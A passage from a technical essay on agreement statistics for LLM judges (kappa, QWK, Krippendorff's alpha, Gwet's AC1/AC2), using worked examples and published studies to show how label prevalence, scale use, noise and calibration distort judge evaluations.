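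The 200-item example supports the reply. In the balanced set, each rater says no 100 times, and the other agrees on 90 of those. In the skewed set, each says no 20 times, and the other agrees on only 10. Doewes and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which two raters both give a 9 to 995 of 1,000 essays, both give one essay an 8, and differ on the other four. QWK is 0.488, far below the 0.70 that essay scorers usually require. The raters agreed on only one of the five essays that either of them scored below 9, so the low QWK is less of a paradox than the paper suggests.

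A low kappa on such a set doesn't show that the raters are poor, either. They might be very good at separating weak essays from strong ones, but five essays are too few to tell.

### What alpha, AC1 and AC2 count as chance

Several other coefficients use kappa's formula, (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), but calculate expected agreement differently. In the formulas below, π*ₖ* is the share of both raters' combined ratings that fall in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories.

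*Krippendorff's alpha* defines expected agreement as the probability that two ratings drawn from the common pool match. This is close to Σπₖ², with a small correction that shrinks as the sample grows. Cohen's kappa instead uses each rater's own marginal distribution. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes the same contrast between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the ratings. Alpha can handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and penalties that grow with the distance between ratings.

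Pooling the judge's and reference's labels, as alpha does, changes the score when the judge uses a label at the wrong rate. Suppose the reference flags 70 of 100 replies as harmful, and two judges each match it on 70 replies. Kappa is 0.29 for a judge that also flags 70 replies, and 0.44 for a judge that flags only 40. The second judge scores higher because its different flagging rate lowers the expected agreement. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this oddity, too. Alpha narrows the gap slightly, giving 0.29 and 0.40.

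*AC1* is Gwet's own coefficient. Its expected agreement, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives it, is

Σπ*ₖ*(1 − π*ₖ*) / (*K* − 1)

Gwet reasons that raters guess on only some items, and that a guess matches by luck one time in *K*. The AC1 formula estimates how often raters guess from how evenly they spread their ratings across the categories, so it treats heavily skewed ratings as a sign that they rarely guessed. AC1's expected agreement can't exceed 0.5 with two categories or 0.2 with five. With two categories it equals 2π(1 − π), which is the expected *disagreement* in the pooled approach, so when one label dominates, alpha's expected agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0.

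*AC2* extends AC1 to ordinal scales by giving partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the credit is 1 − (*i* − *j*)²/(*K* − 1)². Observed agreement becomes the average credit across items, and the expected term becomes AC1's term multiplied by *K* times the average credit over all *K*² cells. With two categories there are no near misses, so AC2 equals AC1.

### Ten harmful replies in a hundred

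A made-up example shows how far these coefficients can diverge. Of 100 chatbot replies, 10 are harmful. One judge flags five of the harmful replies and no harmless ones, another flags nothing, and a third flags all 10 harmful replies and five harmless ones.

| Judge | Harmful replies found | False alarms | Exact agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
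| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Finds all | 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

For the judge that finds half, kappa's expected agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.86)/0.14 = 0.64. The pooled share of "harmful" ratings is 0.075, so AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.139, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.139)/0.861 = 0.94. For the judge that never flags, kappa is (0.90 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/0.905 = 0.89.

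An AC1 of 0.89 is too high for a judge that would pass every harmful reply. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports the same behavior, with AC1 very close to raw agreement when all the matches fall in one cell. Gwet's reasoning fails here because a judge can produce skewed ratings by ignoring the items as well as by reading them carefully. AC1 is also slightly higher for the judge that misses half the harmful replies (0.942) than for the judge that finds them all (0.936), because flagging fewer replies makes the ratings more skewed. Calling 0.89 "almost perfect" would be even more misleading, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels for kappa to AC1.

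The judge that never flags gets a kappa of 0, just as the constant predictor got a QWK of 0 on HelpSteer2. But the judge with a kappa of 0.64, which is "substantial" on the usual scale, misses half of the harmful replies. Its kappa would also be different on a set with a different share of harmful replies. In the next table, which is also constructed, two judges have fixed error rates and only the mix of items changes.

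| Judge | Kappa, 50 of 100 harmful | Kappa, 10 of 100 harmful | AC1, 50 of 100 harmful | AC1, 10 of 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of harmful and 90% of harmless replies | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Finds half of the harmful replies, no false alarms | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

AC1 stays stable across label mixes when raw agreement does. Its reputation for being less sensitive to prevalence than kappa holds for the first judge, whose exact agreement is 90% on either mix, but not for the second, whose exact agreement rises from 75% to 95% as the harmful replies it tends to miss become rarer. An evaluator who wants measures that don't change with the mix should report the share of harmful replies found and the share of harmless replies flagged, which are the same in both halves of the table.

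### Small samples and skewed scores

Researchers have used QWK as the standard metric for automated essay scoring for over two decades. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) still gives it priority, but acknowledges that it is sensitive to score distributions and to how the scale is defined. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) used a public set of essays and synthetic data to examine how QWK changes with data set size, score imbalance and score range. They found scenarios in which it is unstable or misleading. They argue that the field should move on from QWK, and recommend variants of AC2 as more reliable.

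Sample size matters, especially when one label is rare. Suppose a judge has an even chance of catching each harmful reply and never flags a harmless one. With 10 harmful replies among 100, it will catch between 3 and 7 of them about nine times in ten, which puts kappa between 0.44 and 0.81. With 100 harmful replies among 1,000, kappa will fall between about 0.57 and 0.71 equally often. How precisely kappa is estimated here depends mostly on the number of harmful replies, so adding another thousand harmless ones would help very little.

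AC1 varies less than kappa with luck in sampling, but it is noisier relative to the difference an evaluator wants to detect. As the number caught goes from 3 to 7, AC1 rises from 0.92 to 0.96, so luck can shift the score by 0.04. A judge that never flags anything scores 0.89 on AC1, only 0.05 below a judge that catches half. On kappa, luck can shift the score by 0.37, and the difference between those two judges is 0.64.

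Doewes and colleagues showed that the mix of labels can change quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) even when the number of correct predictions stays the same. They trained a model to score essays from 0 to 3, and it matched the human score on 66% of essays, with a QWK of 0.765. They then edited the table of results by hand, moving correct predictions into score 1 without changing the total number correct. QWK fell to 0.599, which would be enough to get a previously accepted system rejected. Next, they swapped two counts on the table's diagonal, which holds the correct predictions. They exchanged the largest count, 1,000 essays, with a count of 5, and QWK rose to 0.855.

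The formula for QWK in terms of variances explains both changes. When more essays share a middle score, the variance of the ratings shrinks, so the same errors are larger relative to it and QWK falls. When the common score is instead at an end of the scale, the other essays are further from it, which increases the variance and raises QWK. A skewed set can therefore have a low or a high QWK, depending on where the common score lies on the scale.

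### Longer scales

When scores span a wider range, exact agreement can be much lower at the same QWK. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) reports a QWK of 0.721 on each of two sets of student essays. Exact agreement is 65.3% on the first set, where scores run from 2 to 12, and 29.2% on the second, where they run from 2 to 24. The sets also differ in their essays and questions, so the range may not account for all of the difference.

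Doewes and colleagues combined the same two people's marks in different ways and found that linear kappa changed less than QWK on five of the six prompts they tested. For this reason, they consider linear kappa the most balanced choice. They add that the 0.70 threshold applies to quadratic weights, so anyone who switches to linear weights needs a new threshold.

Asking raters to use a longer scale differs from relabeling their existing marks. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs rate 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. The researchers averaged each item's human scores and its LLM scores separately, then computed the intraclass correlation between the two averages. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Multiplying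 every 0–5 score by 20 would leave the correlation unchanged, so the differences must come from how people and models used the scales, or from chance.

The study is decent evidence that results on different scales aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that 0–5 is best, because the best scale varied by benchmark and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The 0–100 scale did best on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots.

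The same data contain a version of the prevalence paradox for numerical scores. These are the results on the 0–5 scale:

| Benchmark | Average error, as a share of the scale | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.5% | 0.517 |
| STS-B | 10.2% | 0.905 |

On MT-Bench, the LLMs' scores were closer to people's scores but correlated with them much less. Li and colleagues explain that average error can stay small even when a judge misses the differences between items, whereas the intraclass correlation measures error relative to those differences. If nearly all the answers deserve about a 4, a judge can give everything a 4 and rarely be far off. Pooling benchmarks hides this problem because the large differences between easy and hard sets raise the correlation. Agreement among the six LLMs on the 0–5 scale was 0.944 over all 150 items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval,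 a set of summaries.

### Does AC2 solve the problem?

In the example with ten harmful replies, AC2 equals AC1, and the judge that never flags anything scores 0.89. Adding categories can raise this score further. Suppose people rate 90 replies 1 for harm and ten replies 3, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a judge rates all 100 replies 1. With quadratic weights, each two-step miss gets partial credit of 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, so observed agreement is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.975. Expected agreement is 0.089, so AC2 is (0.975 − 0.089)/(1 − 0.089) = 0.97, while QWK is 0.

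Albatarni and Elsayed's criticisms of QWK are therefore stronger than their case for replacing it with AC2. AC2 can't establish that a judge's ratings depend on what it reads, but it is a reasonable supplement when the evaluator already knows that they do and wants a summary of how close they are to the reference ratings.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) also prefer AC2 for skewed ratings. They compared six LLM judges with human raters on a legal research tool. Five of the judges scored as follows.

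| Judge | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o scores highest on every measure, so the choice of coefficient wouldn't have changed which judge to use. It does affect the ranking of weaker judges, since Llama 2 is 0.11 below Prometheus on alpha but slightly above it on quadratic AC2. The columns differ in how they weight disagreements as well as in how they treat chance. GPT-4o's alpha is higher than its exact agreement, which is possible only if alpha gives partial credit for near misses, and Mistral's AC2 rises by 0.20 when the weights change from linear to quadratic. A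 reader who compared kappa with AC2 in this table might blame skewed labels for a difference that comes largely from the weights.

### One stray answer in 1,800

Safety labels are often extremely skewed, because most replies to ordinary users are harmless and few are refusals. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict on a reply after translation. One set had 300 replies to questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, and the other had 56 replies to questions about violence and similar harms, with each reply in six languages. These are the results for one yes-or-no question, whether the reply was a refusal.

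| Judge | Overlap, advice | Alpha, advice | Overlap, violence | Alpha, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 | 93.70% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |

Command-A and Gemini have nearly the same overlap on the advice set, but their alphas are 0.00 and 0.86. A handful of answers could account for the difference. With 300 replies in six languages each, a judge gives 1,800 answers, which form 4,500 pairs of answers about the same reply. If the judge says "refusal" once and "not a refusal" 1,799 times, five pairs disagree, the overlap is 99.89%, and alpha is exactly 0. If the judge also calls one other reply a refusal in all six languages, five pairs still disagree, but alpha rises to 0.86. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer every time, so its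 alpha is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high overlap with low alpha reflects the prevalence of one label "rather than genuine evaluation reliability". That is fair for the overlap, but an alpha of 0.00 that depends on one answer isn't evidence of unreliability. On the violence set, where refusals are common, Command-A's overlap is lower and its alpha is 0.91. The advice set has too few refusals to test whether a judge recognizes one. AC1 on the advice set would be above 0.99 for all four judges, repeating the overlap without showing how scarce refusals were.

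### Missing ties in a 38-point gap

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that exact agreement overstates how well LLM judges perform. Their version of MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of two replies, each with a human verdict of "A", "B" or "tie". All 21 judges had a kappa between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below their exact agreement, with an average gap of 38.6 points. Some judges also ranked differently under kappa than under exact agreement.

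| Judge | Exact agreement | Rank | Kappa | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 1 | 0.484 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 2 | 0.511 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 6 | 0.440 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 7 | 0.465 | 5 |

The paper attributes the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because the three labels are balanced. But with 85% agreement and expected agreement of 1/3, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.78, not the 0.48 the paper gives. To produce Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures, expected agreement would have to be about 0.69. That would require one of the three verdicts to make up about 82% of the people's verdicts and about 82% of the judge's.

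Human ties probably explain most of the gap between exact agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues say they exclude comparisons that people called a tie from exact agreement, but kappa appears to include them. In a constructed set of 100 comparisons, people prefer A in 40, prefer B in 40 and call 20 a tie. A judge that never answers "tie" picks A and B 50 times each and matches people on 68 of the 80 comparisons where they had a preference, so its exact agreement without ties is 68/80 = 85%. Over all 100 comparisons, its agreement is 68%, expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, and kappa is 0.28/0.60 = 0.47. The gap is 38 points, almost the average that the paper reports. Without the ties, kappa would be 0.70 and the gap only 15 points.

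Other figures in the paper fit this explanation. RewardBench has no human ties, and the formula nearly reproduces the kappa reported there. Claude Sonnet 4 has 94.4% exact agreement, which implies a kappa of 0.888 if expected agreement is 0.50, and the paper reports 0.886. On MT-Bench, alpha is lower than kappa for every judge, which suggests that judges and people use the labels at different rates. On RewardBench, the two coefficients are identical.

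Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 6th to 13th may then have little to do with chance. Its alpha is 0.017 below its kappa, compared with 0.005 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may call fewer ties than people do. The fall is also smaller than it sounds, because the 6th and 13th kappas differ by only 0.021. Reporting a chance-corrected coefficient next to exact agreement is still good advice, as long as both cover the same comparisons.

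Judges' rankings change much more between benchmarks than between metrics. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers. Kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, but all 21 lie between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences there can move a judge many places.

### Agreement of a judge with itself

Norman and colleagues also used alpha to measure *test-retest reliability*, which is how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same items again. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992) but also the worst *position bias*, a preference for a reply because of where it appears. Each pair of replies appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time. Qwen's share was 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability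 of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

On JudgeBench, Qwen's test-retest reliability was 0.979, yet it changed its verdict on 37% of items when the two replies swapped places. Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but a fixed preference for one position is perfectly repeatable, so reversing the order can reveal it while repeating the test in the same order can't.

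## What a high agreement score can hide

High agreement with people is better evidence than a judge's agreement with itself, but it can also hide faults because every metric misses some errors.

### The right order on the wrong scale

*Rank correlation* measures how similarly two raters order the same items. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

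Suppose people give five essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Both rank correlations are 1, although every mark is four points too high. Exact agreement is 0 and QWK is 0.2. A teacher who wants to find the best two essays can use the judge's marks as they are. But if the pass mark is 5, people pass two essays and the judge passes all five.

Reporting a correlation next to QWK helps show which kind of fault a judge has. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) splits QWK into Pearson's correlation and a factor for how well the two scales match. The factor is QWK divided by the correlation, so it is 1 when the raters' averages and spreads are equal and smaller otherwise. For the five essays, the correlation is 1 and the factor is 0.2.

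Uto trained BERT, a language model, on human marks and then tested it. Its average correlation with human markers was 0.759 on one set of essays and 0.571 on another, and its QWK was 0.752 and 0.538. The scale factor was therefore at least 0.94 on average, and nearly all the shortfall in agreement came from imperfect correlation. An LLM judge given only a written rubric has no examples of how people use the scale, so its factor could be much lower.

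### Shrinking scores toward the average

Suppose a judge's scores correlate 0.6 with human scores, which have a variance of 1. This table of hypothetical values shows how the metrics change when only the judge's use of the scale varies.

| Judge's scores | Variance | Squared error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread as people's | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One unit too high | 1 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
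| Twice as spread out | 4 | 2.60 | 0.48 |
| Shrunk toward the average by a factor of 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

In the top row, the squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.80 and QWK is 1.2/2 = 0.60. Shrinking the scores cuts both their variance and their covariance with the human scores to 0.36. The squared error is then 0.36 + 1 − 0.72 = 0.64, and QWK is 0.72/1.36 = 0.53. Rank correlation is the same in all four rows because none of the changes reorders the items.

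An imperfect judge's extreme scores are partly due to chance, so moving them toward the average makes them better guesses at the scores people would give. Squared error therefore favors these less extreme scores, while quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) favors scores as spread out as people's, which matches Vaughn and Justice's result.

A judge that ignores the items can even have a lower squared error than one whose scores correlate with people's. If the correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.6, a judge with the same spread as people would have a squared error of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. A judge that gave every item the average human score would have a squared error of 1, though its QWK would be 0.

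Scores shrunk toward the average are good guesses for single items, but they understate how much the whole set varies. If scores follow a bell curve, people put 6.7% of items more than 1.5 units above the average, while the judge with shrunken scores puts only 0.6% there. An evaluator who used this judge to count outstanding essays or severe harms would count less than a tenth as many as people would.

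### What recalibration can repair

An evaluator can use human scores for a small sample to correct a judge's scale without retraining the judge. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of doing this on 62,621 LLM judgments of chatbot replies, summaries and dialogues, all scored from 1 to 5. They call this calibration, though it concerns scores rather than stated probabilities.

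Quantile matching replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. Suppose a judge gives 20% of replies a 3, 40% a 4 and 40% a 5, while people give 10% a 1, 10% a 2, 40% a 3, 30% a 4 and 10% a 5. The judge's 3s end at the 20th percentile, as people's 2s do, so a 3 becomes a 2. Its 4s end at the 60th percentile, as people's 3s do, so a 4 becomes a 3. A 5 stays a 5. The corrected judge is less lenient, but it still gives 40% of replies a 5, because the method can't separate replies that the judge scored the same.

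With quantile matching, the judges' median error fell by 31%, to 0.53 points, and exact agreement rose by 31%, to 55%. But the median Spearman correlation stayed at 0.494, so the judges were no better at telling good replies from bad ones. Quantile matching can merge two scores but can't reverse their order. Some of the other recalibration methods could have reordered replies, but the median correlation didn't change with those either.

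How judges use the scale also affects comparisons between them. Averaged over methods, recalibration closed 84% of the error gap between GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, and GPT-5, leaving 0.023 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from how the two models used the scale. Qwen3.5-2b, an even smaller model, looked close to GPT-5 before recalibration, but the gap then grew from 0.082 to 0.197 points. Failures in reading Qwen3.5-2b's output affected up to 20% of its answers and may explain part of this change.

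Subasic and colleagues also measured how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn the judge's overall distribution into the human one. This distance can reveal that a judge shrinks its scores toward the average, a tendency that mean error can reward. But like any comparison of overall distributions, it can't show whether the right items got the right scores.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

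A judge with *central-tendency bias* avoids the ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, looked for this bias in a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Human raters grade the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate).

The researchers chose 597 drawings from a national study of older Americans, with 100 for each grade except 0, which had 97. Four LLMs graded them using a written rubric. For comparison, the researchers trained several vision models on other drawings from the same study, and the table includes the most accurate one. A drawing graded 3 or lower counts as a sign of impairment.

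| Model | Average error | Within one grade | Impaired drawings flagged | Healthy drawings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vision model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 was within one grade of the reference slightly more often than the trained model. Its QWK would also be high, between 0.82 and 0.84 if its own grades had a variance between 2 and 2.9, because the reference grades have a variance of 2.9 and its mean squared error is 0.90. Yet GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 34 of the 97 unrecognizable drawings and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 accurate ones. It gave most of the others a 1 or a 4, which made little difference to any of these measures. Gemini gave a 5 to just three of the accurate drawings.

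Even a judge with no aversion to extreme grades would show some of this compression, because any error on a 0 has to be upward and any error on a 5 downward. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 erred toward the center on 34.0% of the 597 drawings and the trained model on 25.6%, but GPT-5 made more errors of every kind. The error measures in the paper imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 57% of drawings and the trained model on about 42%, so about 60% of each model's errors were toward the center (0.340/0.57 and 0.256/0.42).

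The researchers also compared slopes, meaning how much a model's average grade rises when the true grade rises by one. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the trained model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096. Over the whole scale, that difference adds up to a quarter of a grade, which is weak evidence of a bias specific to LLMs.

GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 true 0s but to only two of the 100 true 1s, so it can partly tell the two grades apart but gives 0s too rarely. At the top of the scale, it gave a 5 to 22 of the true 5s and to 26 of the true 4s. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 can give a 5 but is biased against doing so. It may instead be unable to tell a 4 from a 5 by the raters' standards, in which case recalibration wouldn't help.

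The researchers conclude that the bias is intrinsic to the models, not a product of the prompt, but their own tests suggest that the prompt matters a good deal, at least at the top of the scale. GPT-5 correctly scored 22% of the true 5s without examples and 52% when given 30 graded examples. When the researchers removed the medical wording from the prompt, the share fell to 5%. Examples made less difference for true 0s, raising the share scored correctly from 35% to 41%.

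Errors at the ends of the scale also matter less for screening than the paper suggests, because grading a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 doesn't move a drawing across the cut-off. Grading a healthy drawing 3 or lower is a more serious error. GPT-5.4 is within one grade nearly as often as GPT-5, but it passes only 45% of healthy drawings, while GPT-5 passes 81%.

### Noise in the human labels

Human marks contain errors, so even a perfect judge wouldn't match them perfectly. Uto estimates the highest QWK a judge could reach, using a theory that treats each mark as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average mark an essay would get from a very large pool of raters. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in marks that comes from true scores.

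For example, suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and each rater's errors also have a variance of 1. One rater's marks then have a reliability of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging two raters' marks halves the error variance, which raises the reliability to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The true scores have a covariance of 1 with the averaged marks, so a judge that gave every true score would have a correlation of 1/√(1 × 1.5) = 0.82 with those marks, which is the square root of their reliability. If the judge's scores were then rescaled to have the same average and spread as the averaged marks, its QWK would also be about 0.82.

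A judge with errors as large as one rater's would score only √(0.5 × 0.67) = 0.58 against the averaged marks, and the two raters would score only 0.5 against each other. Researchers often treat agreement between two people as the highest score a judge could get. In this example, a judge no better than either person would exceed it, because the average is less noisy than one person's marks.

The example is close to Uto's estimates for ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. The marks in ASAP, a set of school essays, are less noisy.

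| QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Judge as noisy as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Two raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger scoring model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, a judge exactly as good as a human rater would fail the usual requirement of a QWK of 0.70. BERT's QWK is much lower on ELLIPSE than on ASAP, but it exceeds the agreement between two raters only on ELLIPSE. Noisy labels explain only part of the drop, because BERT reaches 81% of the perfect judge's QWK on ASAP and 66% on ELLIPSE. The stronger models come from other papers with somewhat different test conditions, so their distance from the perfect judge's QWK is approximate.

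The formula worked well in simulations. When Uto gave simulated raters large errors, the formula predicted a ceiling of 0.901, and a judge given the true scores reached 0.890. But the simulated errors were independent, and real raters can share a bias. If both raters overrate long essays, averaging their marks won't remove the bias, and the formula counts it as part of the true score. A model that learns the same bias then gets credit for agreeing with the raters, so a QWK above a human rater's doesn't prove that the model is a better judge of writing.

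### More than one reasonable label

Raters can also disagree because an item has more than one reasonable label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare *forced-choice* rating, where a rater picks one option, with *response-set* rating, where the rater picks every option that seems reasonable. Most test sets contain only forced choices, which don't show whether a rater found other options reasonable too.

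Forced choice can favor the wrong AI judge, as this made-up example shows. Several people rate one reply as toxic or not toxic, and each judge rates it many times.

| | Choose "toxic" if forced | Of the rest, also accept "toxic" | Accept "toxic" in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 51% |
| Judge A | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Judge B | 45% | 10% | 45% + 0.1 × 55% = 50.5% |

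Judge A matches the forced choices exactly. But if a company wants to block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, judge B would block this one, as people would, and judge A would let it through.

Guerdan and colleagues found that real judges differ a lot in the middle column, from 10% to 53% when LLMs rated the fluency of summaries. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo's forced choices best fitted the human ones, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet better estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, and reports that standard validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

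These figures show what could happen, because the people in these data sets gave only forced choices. To fill in their response sets, the researchers tried a range of values based on what the LLMs did. When the researchers assumed that few people would accept a second answer, comparing the full distribution of forced choices worked nearly as well as using response sets. Using response sets worked clearly better once they assumed that 20% to 30% of those who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one.

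The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, so that raters can record when they see two reasonable answers. Where the ratings already exist, it can be enough to collect two ratings per item for a small sample: the rater's single choice and the set of all answers the rater finds reasonable (the response set). In the experiments, 100 of these paired ratings led to almost as good a choice of judge as complete response sets.

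Uto's method would count all disagreement of this kind as noise. Asking the same people again would help to show how much of it really is. Raters who change their own answers are adding noise, but raters who repeat their answers and still disagree with each other probably interpret the task differently. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that existing benchmarks have no repeat ratings from people, so nobody can run this check on them.

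### A judge that repeats its mistakes

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open LLMs as judges three times each, with the same prompts and settings. One test was SummaC, in which a judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Accuracy in the table is the average of the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

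| Judge | Alpha between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The more consistent judges are also more accurate here, but the last column shows that consistency isn't the cause. LLMs normally choose each word partly at random. With this sampling turned off, a judge gives the same answer every time, so alpha between its runs would be 1. Llama would then look perfectly reliable even though its accuracy is little better than chance.

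Turning sampling off doesn't seem to improve accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points because it cancels some of the random errors. It can't cancel an error that the judge makes every time, such as the position bias that Norman and colleagues found in highly repeatable judges.

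On MT-Bench, where judges compare chatbot conversations, alpha between runs was only 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of comparisons. An evaluator who runs a judge once on such a test can't tell a small difference in accuracy from random variation between runs.

### Judges that agree with one another

Many evaluators use a panel of LLM judges and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026) tested whether fixing the unclear parts makes a panel more accurate. They split each rubric into small criteria and had five LLMs from three companies apply them to a development set. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement, without seeing any human ratings.

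On the SummEval summaries, the new rubric raised alpha among the judges by 0.069, from 0.577 to about 0.65. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had much less effect, so targeting the disputed ones mattered. But the panel got no closer to the human experts. Its Kendall's tau with their ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

Rewriting a rubric can settle a disagreement among judges differently than people would. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is relevant, and judges disagree about summaries that repeat an important point. If an editor told them to mark down all repetition, they would agree more, but their ratings would move away from the experts' if the experts hadn't minded the repetition. The SummEval results are weak evidence of this effect. Tau was 0.022 lower after the targeted rewrite than after the rewrite of other criteria, though the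 confidence interval just includes zero.

The gain in agreement among judges was not general. On medical conversations and on chatbot dialogues, Han and Kim found no clear improvement in the judges' agreement with each other or with people. Tau also depends only on the order of the summaries. The clearer rubric didn't help the judges rank summaries as the experts do, but it could still have brought their scores closer to the experts' on the 1-to-5 scale without changing tau.

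## Scoring probabilities over ordered categories

Kappa and rank correlation need one category per item. An evaluator who uses them on a judge that spreads its probability over the scale has to keep the judge's most likely category and discard the rest. Scoring rules use all the probabilities. An evaluator choosing a scoring rule has to decide whether it should penalize probability on categories near the correct one less than probability on distant ones.

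### Three scores for one forecast

Suppose a judge gives probability *pₖ* to category *k*, out of *K* categories. The three standard scores are all penalties, so lower is better.

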